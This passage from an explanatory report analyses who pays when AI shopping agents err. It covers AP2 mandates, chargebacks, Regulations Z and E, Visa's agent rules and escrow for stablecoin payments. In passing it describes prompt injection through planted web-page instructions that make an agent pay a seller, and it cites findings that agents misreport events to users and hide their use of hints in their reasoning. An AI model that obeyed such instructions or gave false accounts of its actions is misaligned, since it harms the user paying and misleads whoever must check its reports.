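According to AP2's own security analysis, planted instructions can lead an agent to make a poor choice, and AP2 relies on the mandate's limits to contain the damage. Here the limit is $600, and Ana can lose nearly all of it. She could add a minimum connection time to her next mandate, but nobody can list every way a purchase might be useless. Acceptance criteria, which are checks agreed before a job starts, have the same weakness.

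A seller should not be able to end the dispute by producing a valid mandate, because deciding who should pay for the ticket requires other evidence. The most useful would be the list of flights the agent saw. If the list included a direct flight for $590, the agent chose badly and Ana has a complaint against its provider. If the travel site hid that these were separate tickets, she has a better claim against the site.

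### Why the evidence may be missing or unreliable

Often the company being accused holds the evidence. The provider of Ana's agent has the conversation in which she asked for 40 aprons, and Ben's provider has the messages that his agent sent. Even under AP2, the card companies receive only the Payment Mandate, which contains the amount, the seller and a hash of the checkout, but not the list of goods. A bank that wants the full record must ask Ana's agent or Ben for the Checkout Mandate, and AP2 does not specify how long they must keep it or how the bank can get it. If both sides save signed copies, or deposit the hashes with an independent party, neither can later change the record undetected.

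The agent's reasoning is harder to recover. Many providers do not show or keep everything a model writes while it works out what to do. In July, A-Comm Technologies (2026) opened for comment a draft standard for recording what an agent did and why. But a model's written reasoning may not explain its choice. In experiments, language models have often used a hint to reach an answer without mentioning the hint in their reasoning. Pan and colleagues found that agents also sometimes misreport events to their users. A decision-maker should therefore check an agent's explanation against messages, search results and payments.

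Rerunning the agent may not show what went wrong either. Unlike the trading program in *Quoine*, a language model can order 40 aprons in one run and 400 in the next. The provider may also have replaced the model since the sale, and the web pages the agent read may have changed. If the provider saved the exact model, settings and inputs, an expert could run the task 1,000 times and count the errors. The count would help show whether the agent was unreliable, but it could not prove why the agent failed on this occasion.

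Full logs also contain information that people have good reasons to keep private. Ana's log might include her customers' names, and Ben's might include the lowest price he would accept. The provider may regard its instructions to the model as a trade secret. AP2 and Mastercard's format partly address this through selective disclosure, which lets someone reveal one part of a signed record and hide the rest. But this protects the mandate, and the message that settles the dispute may be elsewhere in the log. An independent expert could read the full log and report only what is relevant to the dispute, but would probably cost more than the $400 order of aprons.

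Finally, a dishonest operator can abandon an agent with a bad record and start again with a new name and key. In the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026), the head of the FIDO Alliance says the question of who is really behind an agent is unresolved. AP2 leaves the identification of agents to other systems, while Visa requires a company that enrols to give its legal name, location and a business identifier such as a tax number. Mastercard has a comparable scheme called Know Your Agent, according to the Legal Context Protocol. A permanent name for the software would help Ana in a dispute only if it led to a person or company that could pay.

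### Who should have to prove what happened?

Normally, whoever makes a claim has to prove it, which in most civil cases means showing that it is more likely than not to be true. This is reasonable when both sides have the same emails, but it is much harder on Ana in case C if her stock system shows only that someone used a shared account to delete the records, while Ben's provider could check its logs to see whether his agent did it.

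If a party destroys evidence, many courts can infer that the evidence would have harmed its case. This is only a partial solution, because it usually requires a duty to preserve the evidence, which often begins only when a lawsuit is likely, and because a company that never switched on logging has not destroyed any evidence. The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive is stricter and requires courts to presume that a product, including software, was defective if the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence when ordered to. However, Ana could not use it for her café's records because it does not cover data used for business.

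A wider rule could create a presumption against any business that lets an agent act for it without keeping a log. The business decides whether to keep a log, and the person on the other side cannot create one afterwards. Without such a rule, a business that expects its agent to cause trouble is better off recording nothing.

The objection is that people could invent complaints against businesses with poor records. Ben, who runs a small print shop, may not know what his provider saves. A harsh rule might also push companies to store far more personal data than they need and keep it for far longer.

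A limited presumption would address most of these concerns. The person complaining would first have to show that the agent was involved and that a loss occurred. The presumption would cover only facts that a reasonable log would have recorded, and the other side could still disprove them with other evidence. Providers should carry most of the duty to keep logs, since they can build logging into the product at far lower cost than each customer could.

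In case A, a copy of the Friday promise signed by Ben's system would prove Ana's point without any presumption. If she had only her own agent's unsigned note and Ben had no log, the decision-maker could presume that the note was accurate. In case C, Ana would have to show that Ben's agent was connected to her stock system when the records disappeared. If Ben and his provider could produce no log of what the agent did there, the decision-maker could presume that the agent deleted the records. Ana would still have to prove that restoring them cost $2,500, because she is the one who has the invoice.

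## Can a card payment made by an agent be reversed?

If Ana paid by card, she may be able to get her money back without going to court by asking her bank for a chargeback, in which the banks take the payment back from the seller. Chargebacks work well when a seller fails to deliver, whether a person or an agent placed the order. A chargeback is less likely to succeed when an agent orders the wrong thing and the seller delivers it. The card rules cover payments the cardholder did not authorise and sellers who broke a promise, and an agent's mistake may not fall under either.

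### From complaint to final loss

Two banks stand between Ana and Ben. The issuer gave Ana her card, and the acquirer takes card payments for Ben. A network such as Visa or Mastercard connects the banks and writes the rules they follow in a dispute. In case A, where Ana paid $400 and no aprons came on Friday, a chargeback would go like this:

1. Ana asks Ben for a refund. If he refuses or doesn't answer, she complains to her issuer. Visa and Mastercard generally allow 120 days, which for a missing delivery run from the day the goods were due.
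2. The issuer picks the category that fits her complaint, such as fraud or non-delivery. It usually gives her a provisional credit of $400, which it can take back later.
3. The issuer reclaims the $400 from Ben's acquirer. The acquirer takes it from Ben, along with a fee that is often $15 to $25.
4. Ben accepts the loss or sends evidence, such as proof of delivery. Visa generally allows 30 days for the reply and Mastercard 45, but acquirers set earlier deadlines so that they have time to pass the evidence on.
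5. If the evidence persuades the issuer, it cancels Ana's credit and Ben gets his money back. Otherwise the banks can exchange further evidence, a stage called pre-arbitration.
6. If neither bank gives way, one of them can ask the network to decide. Network arbitration is a ruling on documents, without a hearing. The losing bank pays fees of several hundred dollars, and an acquirer can pass them on to Ben.

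Disputes over small orders are rarely worth taking to the last step. Suppose the fees are $500. Ben gains $400 if he wins and loses $500 if he doesn't, so at even odds he loses $50 on average. Continuing makes financial sense only if his chance of winning is above about 56%. For an order this small, the issuer's view of the evidence is usually final.

A chargeback reverses the payment but does not settle who was legally right. Ben can still sue Ana for the price if he thinks the issuer was wrong, and she can still sue him if she loses the chargeback dispute.

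### Why the seller usually pays first

The seller, called the merchant in the card business, pays first because of its contract. The network can require Ben's acquirer to return the money, and the acquirer's agreement with Ben lets it take the same amount from him. If Ben has gone out of business, the acquirer bears the loss. This arrangement makes sense for missing goods, since Ben knows whether he sent them and buyers would otherwise avoid unfamiliar shops. It is harder to justify when Ana's agent made the mistake, because Ben did not choose her software.

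Chargeflow's *AI Agent Chargeback Liability* (2026) points out that under the main protocols for buying through an agent, the seller is still responsible for refunds and chargebacks, and the agent provider has no liability under the card networks' rules. Chargeflow fights chargebacks for merchants, so it has an interest in making the risk look large, but its guide cites the rules one by one.

The main exception is fraud. If the issuer confirmed the cardholder's identity during an online purchase, the issuer normally bears the loss when the cardholder later reports a stolen card. The usual check is 3-D Secure, in which the issuer examines the buyer's device and behaviour and, if in doubt, asks for proof such as a one-time code. FBT Gibbons' *The Payment Infrastructure Layer* attributes agents' failure of this check to the issuer's system detecting a data-centre address and no typing, then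 asking for a code that the agent cannot receive, so the payment times out. The card networks' own agent programmes replace the check with a payment token, a substitute card number tied to an approved agent. According to Chargeflow, the issuer typically carries the fraud risk on those payments too.

Merchants also have to watch how many disputes they get. Each month, Visa divides the total number of a merchant's fraud reports and disputes by the number of its online and other remote card sales. Since 1 April 2026, the limit in the US, Canada, the EU and the Asia-Pacific region has been 1.5%, and it applies only to merchants with at least 1,500 reports and disputes in the month. If Ben has 300 remote sales and six disputes in a month, his ratio is 2%, but he is far below the 1,500 minimum. Mastercard's programme starts at 100 chargebacks a month, which is still far more than a small print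 shop would have.

Ben is still at risk because his acquirer can set stricter limits of its own. Merchants with high chargeback rates risk penalties or losing their card processing, according to *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, a June 2026 guide from the law firm Goodwin. A shop that cannot take cards may not survive, so a merchant may refund a doubtful complaint just to keep it out of the count.

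### "I did not authorise this" and "this is not what was promised"

A cardholder who disputes a payment as unauthorised is claiming that someone else used the card, so the evidence is about who paid. If the cardholder instead accepts the payment but complains that the purchase was not what the seller promised, the evidence is about the offer and the delivery. Case A is a complaint about a broken promise, and Ana should present it that way. If she reports fraud because it sounds stronger, Ben can defeat her claim by showing that her own agent placed the order.

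Case B fits neither complaint, because Ana's agent made the payment and Ben delivered the 400 aprons it ordered. Neither Visa nor Mastercard has a dispute category for agents' mistakes, as TinyFish's *When the first agent purchase gets disputed* notes, so the issuer has to use an existing one. Chargeflow expects disputes over wrong quantities to be handled as ordinary complaints about the goods. Ben would have a good answer, because the aprons match both his listing and the order. *Agentic commerce liability is still being written*, by Worldpay, which processes payments for merchants, also describes liability as largely unresolved for disputes that go beyond straightforward fraud.

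In the US, the buyer's legal rights also depend on how the agent paid:

| Payment | Rule | If the agent exceeded its instructions | If the goods never came |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer credit card | Regulation Z | Probably authorised | The buyer can dispute the charge |
| Consumer debit card | Regulation E | Probably authorised | No right under the regulation, but the network's chargeback rules apply |
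| Business bank transfer | Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code | Binding if the bank followed the agreed security procedure | No right against the bank |

Regulation Z gives the most protection. It limits a cardholder's loss from unauthorised use to $50. It also lets her dispute a "billing error", which includes goods she did not accept or the seller did not deliver as agreed. The official commentary gives late delivery and the wrong quantity as examples. She must write to the issuer within 60 days of the first statement showing the charge, and she can withhold the disputed amount while the issuer investigates. The issuer must resolve the dispute within two billing cycles, and no later than 90 days. This right does not cover complaints about the quality of goods she has accepted.

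Regulation E mostly deals with payments the consumer did not authorise. She can lose up to $50 if she reports a lost or stolen card within two business days of noticing the loss or theft, up to $500 if she is slower, and more if she ignores a statement for 60 days. The bank has 10 business days to investigate, but it can take up to 90 days to investigate a debit card purchase if it provisionally credits her account first.

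Under Article 4A, a business and its bank agree on a security procedure, such as a password and a code. If the procedure is commercially reasonable and the bank follows it in good faith, the business generally bears the loss even if nobody authorised the payment. Suppose Ana's agent has the login and codes for the café's account and transfers $4,000 to Ben. Ana cannot recover the money from the bank because it followed the agreed procedure.

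### Does giving an agent the card end the first claim?

Regulation E does not treat a transfer as unauthorised if the consumer gave account access to the person who made it. Under the official commentary, this applies even if a family member or co-worker takes more than the consumer allowed. The consumer bears the whole loss until she tells the bank that this person may no longer make transfers. Under Regulation Z, a card payment is authorised if whoever made it had actual, implied or apparent authority. The result is similar because apparent authority can bind Ana to an order she privately forbade.

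Lawyers disagree about how firmly this applies to software. Goodwin considers the matter largely settled between users and their banks, and says a user who gives credentials to a human or an AI is responsible for what the recipient does with them. Chargeflow considers it open because regulators have not applied either definition to AI agents. FBT Gibbons calls it a gap that no regulator has addressed.

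Goodwin's view is more likely to be right for ordinary mistakes, because Regulation E depends on whether the consumer gave access, not on whether whoever received it obeyed her. The view is weaker if someone hijacks the agent. For example, a dishonest seller might plant instructions on a web page that make Ana's agent pay him. Ana gave access to her provider, not to the seller. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which writes Regulation E, has said that a consumer has not given access in this sense when a fraudster tricks her into revealing account details. Tricking her agent looks similar, but no regulator has said that the same rule applies.

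A consumer who loses confidence in an agent should tell her bank as well as the provider, because under Regulation E the agent's later payments become unauthorised when she tells the bank, not when she tells the provider.

### What Ana loses by buying for a business

Case A would be easy if Ana had bought the aprons for a family party. Late delivery is a billing error under Regulation Z, so her issuer would have to investigate and she could withhold the $400 while it did.

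Because she bought them for her café, she loses most of that protection. Regulation E covers only accounts opened mainly for personal, family or household use, and Regulation Z's billing-error rules do not apply to business credit. The $50 limit on unauthorised use still applies to most small businesses, but it does not cover late delivery.

She can still ask for a chargeback, because the card networks' rules on missing goods also cover business cards. But those rules bind the banks, so if her issuer thinks a $400 dispute is not worth the effort, no regulation requires it to pursue the dispute for her. A personal credit card would have been safer, because the official commentary to Regulation Z treats a personal account as consumer credit even if its owner occasionally uses it for business.

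Either way, the issuer needs evidence of the promised date. Without a signed offer or a date at the checkout, Ben can say the order is still within his normal delivery time. If the aprons arrive on Monday, Ana has to return them or offer to, since she cannot keep both the aprons and the $400. A chargeback returns no more than she paid, so it won't cover the extra cost of buying aprons elsewhere by Friday.

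### The EU and the UK

Ana would be in a stronger position if her café were in Birmingham. UK law gives businesses with fewer than ten staff and a turnover of up to €2 million the same payment protections as consumers, and she has eight staff. EU countries can choose whether to do the same.

Under the EU's Payment Services Directive, which the UK copied into its own law before it left, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it or to a series of payments that includes it. This is better for Ana than the American focus on access, because she can argue that she never consented to a payment outside her limits. The bank has to prove that she authorised the payment, and a record that someone used her card is not necessarily enough. If the bank can't prove this, it must refund her by the end of the next business day. She has up to 13 months to complain, and her own loss is usually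 capped at €50, or £35 in the UK. But the directive also requires her to keep her passwords and codes safe. If she pasted them into a chat with her agent, the bank could call that gross negligence and make her bear the whole loss.

Another part of the directive may also apply to purchases by agents. It covers payments collected by the seller, such as hotel and car-hire bills, where the customer did not approve an exact amount in advance. If the bill is higher than she could reasonably have expected from her past spending, she has eight weeks to ask her bank for a full refund. A customer who tells an agent to buy whatever the café needs has not approved an exact amount either. Banks would probably reply that the agent approved the amount at checkout, and no court appears to have decided the point.

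The directive does not cover late aprons. In most of the EU, Ana would depend on the networks' chargeback rules, as in the US. In the UK, section 75 of the Consumer Credit Act makes a credit card issuer liable alongside the seller if the seller breaks the contract or makes a false statement. That liability could include the extra cost of replacements. Sole traders can often use section 75 too. It applies to items priced above £100 and up to £30,000, so the issuer might object that each of Ana's 40 aprons was priced too low to qualify.

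Consumers in both places can also return most online purchases within 14 days without giving a reason, which is a simple remedy when an agent buys the wrong toaster. Ana can't use this right because she bought for a business and it doesn't cover goods made to order.

### What Visa's rules say about agents

Visa has gone furthest in writing rules for agents. Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti (2026), in *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions*, date its framework to 18 April 2026. The current version is in section 4.1.23 of the Visa Core Rules, in the edition of 24 October 2026; earlier editions had it as 4.1.24. As Chargeflow sets out, the section requires the following:

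- The agent provider must check the cardholder's identity and obtain consent before it stores a card, and her instructions must have an expiry date (4.1.23.3).
- The agent may buy only within the criteria the cardholder set (4.1.23.4).
- An order confirmation must remain available for at least 120 days (4.1.23.8).
- The cardholder is responsible for any action of a registered provider, as if she had made the payment herself (4.1.23.10).

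The second and fourth rules can conflict. If Ana set a limit of 40 aprons and her agent bought 400, the provider has broken rule 4.1.23.4, but Ana still seems to be responsible for the purchase under rule 4.1.23.10. Visa has not published a procedure for this conflict or told issuers how to weigh the clause. Visa can disqualify a provider that breaks the rules, but that does not return Ana's money.

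The clause is less drastic than it looks, because it would affect Ana only through her issuer's decision or the terms of her card. Visa describes its rulebook as governing the financial institutions that take part in its system, and it sends cardholders with questions about a payment to their issuer. A network rule also cannot take away rights that Regulation Z or Regulation E gives to consumers. The clause would most likely stop an issuer from treating a registered agent's payment as fraudulent, but it would not affect complaints about missing aprons.

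The 120 days run from the date of the payment, but the time limit for disputing a missing service generally runs from the date the service was due. If an agent books a hotel six months ahead and the hotel has no room, the confirmation may no longer exist when the dispute starts.

Visa says it tries to prevent overspending by checking an agent's request for a payment token against the user's authenticated instructions, then checking the merchant's charge against that request. If a $4,000 charge got past a $500 limit, one of these checks failed, and it would be odd to make Ana pay for that.

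### Mastercard, American Express and ChatGPT Wallet

Mastercard's public processing rules do not mention agents, according to FBT Gibbons and Chargeflow. Mastercard's Agent Pay programme issues tokens tied to registered agents and helps merchants recognise them. Adams (2026) reports in *Payment giants battle the fear factor in agentic commerce* that Visa and Mastercard released more products for managing agent risk in September and are working with the payments company Ant International on a shared way to identify agents. These measures should reduce fraud, but a merchant who can identify the agent that ordered 400 aprons still does not know who has to pay for them.

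American Express has promised the most to cardholders. In April 2026 it announced that it would protect eligible customers from charges caused by a registered agent's error. Its terms, set out in *The next generation of commerce*, cover purchases that deviate from an instruction the cardholder authenticated, provided the agent sent that instruction to American Express. The customer must first start a return with the seller where possible. The company may refuse claims based on subjective requests, such as one for the "best" hotel.

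Ana would have a good claim if she had authenticated an order for 40 aprons and her agent bought 400, but no claim if the agent had written 400 into the instruction and she had approved it. She would also have no claim for the flight with the 40-minute connection, because that ticket met every condition she gave. The published terms describe the cover as being for "the future" and give no start date, so a cardholder should confirm that it has begun before relying on it.

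ChatGPT Wallet is already in use on a small scale. OpenAI launched it with American Express, Mastercard and Visa on 13 November 2026, at first only for US subscribers to its Pro plan. In *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), OpenAI promises a security check for every purchase. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet With Amex, Mastercard and Visa* (2026), the user sees the items, the total and the card, and approves them with her face or fingerprint. The card network then issues a token, so neither the agent nor the seller sees the real card number.

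Under OpenAI's terms, as Chargeflow summarises them, a user's approval covers only the merchant, items, amount and delivery details on the screen, and the user must approve again if an important detail changes. This would help Ana in both cases. She would probably have noticed a charge of $4,000, and a delivery date on the approval screen would be good evidence of Ben's promise. But OpenAI does not decide or pay for refunds or chargebacks unless the law requires it to. Users keep their normal card protections and deal with the seller and the issuer.

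Users may not always have to approve every purchase. Steele (2026) reports in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* that OpenAI expects users to delegate more over time. Without the approval screen, a user would lose her best chance of catching an error before she pays.

### False claims and the merchant's side

Some buyers already dispute purchases they did make, which merchants call friendly fraud, and agents give them a new excuse. Regulation Z gives no right to a refund merely because the buyer dislikes a purchase, so, as Goodwin points out, a customer who regrets an agent's choice has an incentive to describe it as a failed delivery. Other customers are honestly confused because they see a charge on their statement and do not remember asking for anything, and the merchant cannot easily tell the two groups apart.

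Merchants usually counter a false fraud claim by showing that the buyer browsed the site, filled a basket and paid from a familiar device. Visa also lets them point to two earlier, undisputed purchases by the cardholder that match the new one in details such as the internet address or the device. When an agent shops, that address may belong to its provider and be shared by thousands of unrelated customers. Ben therefore needs other evidence, such as the agent's signed identity and the customer's mandate. Visa's clause on cardholder responsibility should help him, because he can answer a customer who denies responsibility for the order by proving that a registered agent placed it.

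Banks also have trouble with these claims, because an issuer may see what an agent spent but not what the customer allowed, according to PYMNTS's conference report *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026). EMVCo's draft framework is meant to give banks and merchants access to that information, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026). Until banks have it, an issuer may have to decide whether to believe its own customer or an order record from a shop it doesn't know.

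Chargeflow illustrates how this could affect a merchant's dispute ratio. Suppose 0.6% of a shop's ordinary orders end in a dispute and 6% of its agents' orders do. If agents place a fifth of all orders, the overall rate is 0.2 × 6% + 0.8 × 0.6% = 1.68%, which is above Visa's 1.5% threshold. The 6% is invented, and the true rate could be much lower if agents shop carefully. But the networks count a dispute over an agent's mistake like any other, so a merchant could come under scrutiny for errors in software it didn't choose.

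Merchants can refuse to deal with agents, and Steele notes that some retailers already ban them. Large merchants can instead make the agent provider accept the risk by contract. Goodwin doubts that smaller merchants have the bargaining power to do this, so the losses are most likely to fall on the merchants least able to absorb them.

### Who should pay for an agent's mistake?

The case for charging the cardholder is much the same as the case for holding her to the contract. She chose the agent and could limit what it may buy, although she cannot control how the model behaves. Easy refunds would also give her little reason to read the approval screen.

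Taking the money from the merchant is easiest because the existing system already does this. That is fair if the merchant failed to deliver, misled the agent, or accepted an order that was obviously wrong, but unfair if it correctly filled an order that looked normal.

Banks can afford the loss and spread it over millions of customers. American Express may be willing to accept it because its cover gives people a reason to use its cards. But a bank that cannot see the customer's instructions to the agent can do little to prevent mistakes and will find it hard to tell a real mistake from an excuse.

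The provider is best placed to prevent errors. It sees both the instruction and the purchase, it can add a check for unusual quantities, and one fix helps all its users. *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?* (Wagman, 2026) suggests placing the loss on whoever can prevent it most cheaply. Wagman's precedent is the move to chip cards, when the card industry made the party that had not adopted chips bear certain losses from counterfeit cards. This gave shops and banks a strong reason to upgrade. She also warns that private standards are weak on liability because each company that helps write them would prefer the loss to fall on another.

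The provider should therefore pay when a reliable record shows that the purchase broke a clear instruction. The cardholder should bear the risk of vague requests, as American Express proposes, and the merchant should remain responsible for its own promises. The cost to providers could be modest. If an agent makes a refundable mistake in one of every 200 purchases, and the average purchase is $50, the provider would pay an average of 25 cents per purchase before any returns. Expensive purchases would need a higher charge or a limit.

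TinyFish's *Four stories about the same purchase* notes that, under Visa's rules, the provider has no role in authorising or settling the payment. The issuer can therefore reclaim money from Ben's acquirer, but it currently has no way to collect from the provider, whose software made the mistake. Visa already registers providers and could require them to deposit money for such claims.

Providers could avoid paying by making the user approve every purchase. That is reasonable if the approval screen shows her what she needs to know. For the flight with the 40-minute connection, the screen would have to show the connection time and the separate tickets as clearly as the $580 price.

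## What can be done when a payment is final?

A chargeback works because Ben's acquirer can take money back from him. If Ana's agent pays with a stablecoin, a digital token designed to hold the value of a currency such as the dollar, there is no acquirer. The token exists on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep jointly and that no single company can edit. Once the ledger shows that $400 has moved from Ana to Ben, her bank cannot reverse the payment. She keeps her legal claims against Ben, but she has to find him and either persuade him to pay or sue him.

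### How an x402 payment works

The most widely used protocol for such payments by agents is x402, developed by the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. A foundation with 40 members, including Visa, Mastercard and Stripe, took it over in July, according to the Linux Foundation (2026).

Suppose Ana's agent wants to check a delivery address with an online service that charges one cent per check. As Coinbase describes the process:

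1. The agent asks the service for the check.
2. The service replies with the price, the account to pay and the tokens it accepts.
3. The agent signs a payment for that amount to that account and sends its request again with the payment attached.
4. The service passes the payment to a facilitator, a company that verifies the signature.
5. The service does the work, and the facilitator then submits the payment to the blockchain and covers the network's fee.
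6. The service sends the agent its answer and a reference for the payment.

The payment takes about a second. It goes straight to the seller's account, so the facilitator never holds money it could return, and no contract lets anyone take the money from the seller later. Coinbase says payments under x402's standard options are irreversible and a seller must send a new transfer to give a refund. It advises buyers to set spending limits, which cap a loss but do not recover it.

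Agents make many of these payments, but the totals are misleading. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports 136.7 million x402 payments on Base, one of the protocol's two main blockchains, between September 2025 and June 2026. They totaled $44.1 million, an average of about 32 cents each. A typical request probably costs less, since a few large payments can raise the average.

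About 85% of the payments went from an account to itself or to a linked account. Inflating the number of payments costs almost nothing when facilitators cover the fees, and services with more payments place higher in public rankings. Services in the protocol's main catalogue received only $187,861 from accounts that the researchers could not link to them. Some of those buyers may still have had hidden links to the sellers, and private sellers outside the catalogue may have received much more. A $400 order of aprons would be a very unusual x402 payment today.

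### Escrow with a deadline

The most practical way to make these payments reversible is to delay them. In escrow, a third party holds the money until the seller has met agreed conditions. On a blockchain, the holder can be a smart contract, a program that holds and moves funds by fixed rules. *Add authCapture scheme specification* (A1igator, 2026) proposed an escrow option for x402, and the protocol's maintainers accepted it in May.

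A smart contract cannot see whether any aprons have left Ben's shop, so someone has to tell it. Mohammadkhani, Khekade and Kakkad (2026), in *Agentic Settlement Protocol*, propose rules for this. Their draft gives the job to an operator, the company that runs the payment system, which in the first version would be their own. Nobody has yet measured how well the design works in practice. Ana's order would go like this:

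1. Ben's order system reserves the stock and sends a signed offer with the price, the deadlines and the refund terms.
2. Ana's agent accepts, and $400 moves from her account into the smart contract.
3. If Ben ships in time, the operator tells the contract to pay him.
4. If he doesn't, the operator returns the money. If the operator does nothing, Ana's agent can take the money back once the hold expires.

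The deadlines must fall in the right order, or Ben could ship the aprons just as Ana takes her money back. If his reservation of the stock ends at 5:00, the hold on her money could end at 4:59, and Ben would have to ship by 4:54. That leaves five minutes for the payment to reach the blockchain before the hold ends.

After the operator pays Ben, Ana has a challenge period in which she can show evidence to an arbiter, who can order a refund. The refund comes from Ben's account or from money held back from his sales, and the operator covers any shortfall. The draft suggests a challenge period of 24 hours for shipped goods and 72 hours for custom orders. These periods look too short for goods sent by post. If the operator pays when Ben ships and the parcel takes four days, the period ends before Ana can open the box, and she has to rely on Ben's returns policy.

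Apart from its fee, the operator can send the money only to Ben or back to Ana, but it could pay Ben for a parcel he never sent. Its signed record shows only that Ben's system reported a shipment. Buyers can also abuse escrow by contesting a good delivery to avoid paying. A refund is automatic at the deadline unless it is contested, in which case it takes as long as the arbiter needs. The arbiter could be a company that both sides trust or a panel of paid jurors who vote on the blockchain.

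### What a seven-day hold costs the seller

Suppose Ben makes one $400 sale a day and escrow holds each payment for seven days. He always has $2,800 (7 × $400) that he cannot use. If he borrows that amount at 12% a year, the interest is $336 a year, or 92 cents per sale.

The interest is small compared with the fees. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (2026) gives Stripe's standard US rate for online card payments as 2.9% plus 30 cents, which is $11.90 on a $400 sale. Mohammadkhani and colleagues use an operator's fee of 1.5% in their example, which would be $6. With the interest, escrow would cost Ben $6.92 per sale, less than the card fee.

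Getting started is harder. If cloth and ink cost $250 per order, Ben has to spend $1,750 on the first seven orders before any money arrives. A shop that cannot borrow may have to turn orders away. The operator could instead hold back just 5% of each sale, but escrow would then contain only $140 after seven days of sales, too little to refund one order.

### Tokens with a reversal window

Escrow protects only buyers who arranged it before they paid. *ERC-20R and ERC-721R* (Wang, Wang and Boneh, Stanford, 2022) proposes building the protection into the token itself. The design is for tokens on Ethereum, one of the largest blockchains, and makes every transfer reversible for a fixed period, such as four days.

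A victim posts a request with evidence and a deposit, which she loses if the judges reject the request. The judges take a day or two to decide whether to freeze the money. If they do, it stays frozen until the end of a full hearing, which may last weeks or months.

Stolen money moves quickly, so freezing only the thief's account would achieve little. If a thief takes $400 and sends $100 to each of two other accounts, the program freezes the remaining $200 and the $100 in each of the other accounts. The owners of those two accounts may be honest people who sold the thief something.

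The researchers had theft in mind, so a late delivery of aprons would not qualify unless the judges accepted wider grounds. They rejected an earlier design that let senders recall a payment at will for 30 days, because a buyer could wait until the seller had done the work and then take the money back.

An honest seller receives the tokens at once but may be unable to use them. An exchange that accepted them from Ben could lose them if an earlier holder reported a theft, so it would probably make him wait four days. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *R-Pool and Settlement Markets for Recoverable ERC-20R Tokens*, suggest that he could sell them at a discount to investors who accept that risk. With a 1% chance of reversal, he would get at most $396 for his $400 of tokens. A thief would also like to sell before the freeze, so the investors need a risk rating for each seller. Any movement of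 money in the seller's account cancels the rating, so a thief can't get a good one just before the theft and use it to sell the stolen tokens.

Circle, the company behind the stablecoin USDC, did some of this work and later returned to escrow. Its *Refund Protocol* (2025) is a smart contract that works with existing tokens. An arbiter sets the holding period and can refund the buyer or let the seller withdraw early for an agreed fee. When the period ends, the seller can withdraw without the arbiter's permission. The arbiter cannot send the money to an account of its choosing, but Circle points out that a dishonest arbiter could buy goods through another account, keep them and approve its own refund.

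### Freezes by the issuer and changes to the blockchain

The company that issues a stablecoin can often freeze tokens in anyone's account. Paxos, for example, reserved the right to freeze and remove the dollar tokens of people involved in illegal activity. A freeze takes effect almost immediately once the issuer orders it, but the decision can be slow. FBT Gibbons notes that consumers generally have no right to demand a freeze, and that most issuers wait for a request from a court or a government body. By the time the issuer acts, the thief may have exchanged the tokens for something else.

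This power is useful against a large theft, and it doesn't make honest sellers wait for their money. It does almost nothing for Ana, because no issuer is likely to freeze Ben's account over late aprons. It is also dangerous because one company can cut off anyone's money, by mistake or under political pressure, and a seller who unknowingly accepted stolen tokens may have trouble getting a hearing.

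If nobody can reverse a transfer, the people who run the blockchain can still agree to change the ledger. In June 2016 an attacker exploited a flaw in The DAO, an investment fund that ran as a smart contract on Ethereum, and took about 3.6 million ether, then worth roughly $50 million. The fund's rules prevented the attacker from withdrawing the ether for several weeks. In July most of the people who ran Ethereum's computers switched to new software that moved the ether to a contract where investors could reclaim it. A minority refused and kept the old ledger, which survives as a separate currency, Ethereum Classic.

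The rescue took about five weeks, even though the theft threatened the whole network and the money was locked in place. Nobody will organize a similar rescue to recover a café's loss. If such rescues became common, sellers would be worse off, because a majority that can undo a theft can also undo an honest sale. With stablecoins, the issuer would decide the outcome anyway, since its dollars can back the tokens on only one of the two ledgers that exist after a split.

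### The case for leaving payments final

Finality gives sellers certainty. Ben can start printing as soon as he has the money, without worrying that a customer will falsely deny placing the order two months later.

Finality also makes tiny payments possible. At Stripe's standard rate, the fee on a 31-cent payment is 30.9 cents. Coinbase charges sellers a tenth of a cent per x402 payment after the first 1,000 each month. A dispute process would eliminate that advantage, because one minute of a person's time costs more than most of these payments are worth.

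*The Agent Economy* (Xu, 2026) goes further and argues that agents need automatic settlement because nobody can sue them. A smart contract would check a proof that the work was complete and then release the money. This could work for a calculation that a program can verify, but no such proof exists for aprons. The argument also overlooks that the other side can sue the agents' principals.

Buyers will want a discount for giving up refunds. Suppose 2% of unfamiliar sellers never deliver. On a $400 order paid in advance, the average loss is $8, so a careful buyer would offer no more than $392. Ben would do better to offer escrow, which costs $6.92, than to give an $8 discount. If only 1% of sellers failed to deliver, the fair discount would be $4, and a final payment would be cheaper than escrow. On a one-cent address check, the same 2% risk amounts to an average loss of a fiftieth of a cent,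 and it makes sense for a buyer who gets a bad answer to stop using the service.

The new escrow option in x402 is one sign of this demand. Another is that Coinbase now lets sellers set up x402 payments that they can cancel or refund. But such guarantees will attract business only if buyers' agents look for them, and in Microsoft's simulated market most agents took the first offer they received. Providers should therefore set their agents to use escrow by default when paying an unfamiliar seller in advance for anything expensive, and to use final payments only for small purchases that arrive immediately.

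### What a refund does not undo

A refund returns the money but not the goods. If the aprons arrive late and Ana gets her $400 back from escrow, Ben needs the aprons back, and the smart contract cannot collect them. He may also have paid his supplier $250 for the blank aprons, in a payment that was also final. Unless the supplier takes them back, Ben bears that cost.

Data is harder to return than physical goods. If Ana's agent buys a market report for $20, copies it and then gets a refund, Ana can keep the copy for free because the seller cannot check whether she deleted it. Sellers of data therefore have good reason to insist on final payment, but they could offer a free sample so that buyers can judge the quality first.

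Resale can affect someone who had no part in the dispute. Suppose Ana's agent sells the 360 surplus aprons from case B to a caterer's agent, and an arbiter then refunds her $4,000 because the order was a mistake. The caterer has paid for the aprons and in many countries could keep them. Ben has neither the aprons nor the money, so the arbiter should at least deduct what the caterer paid Ana from her refund. Under the Stanford design, by contrast, stolen digital collectibles go back to the original owner, and an honest buyer loses both the item and the price.

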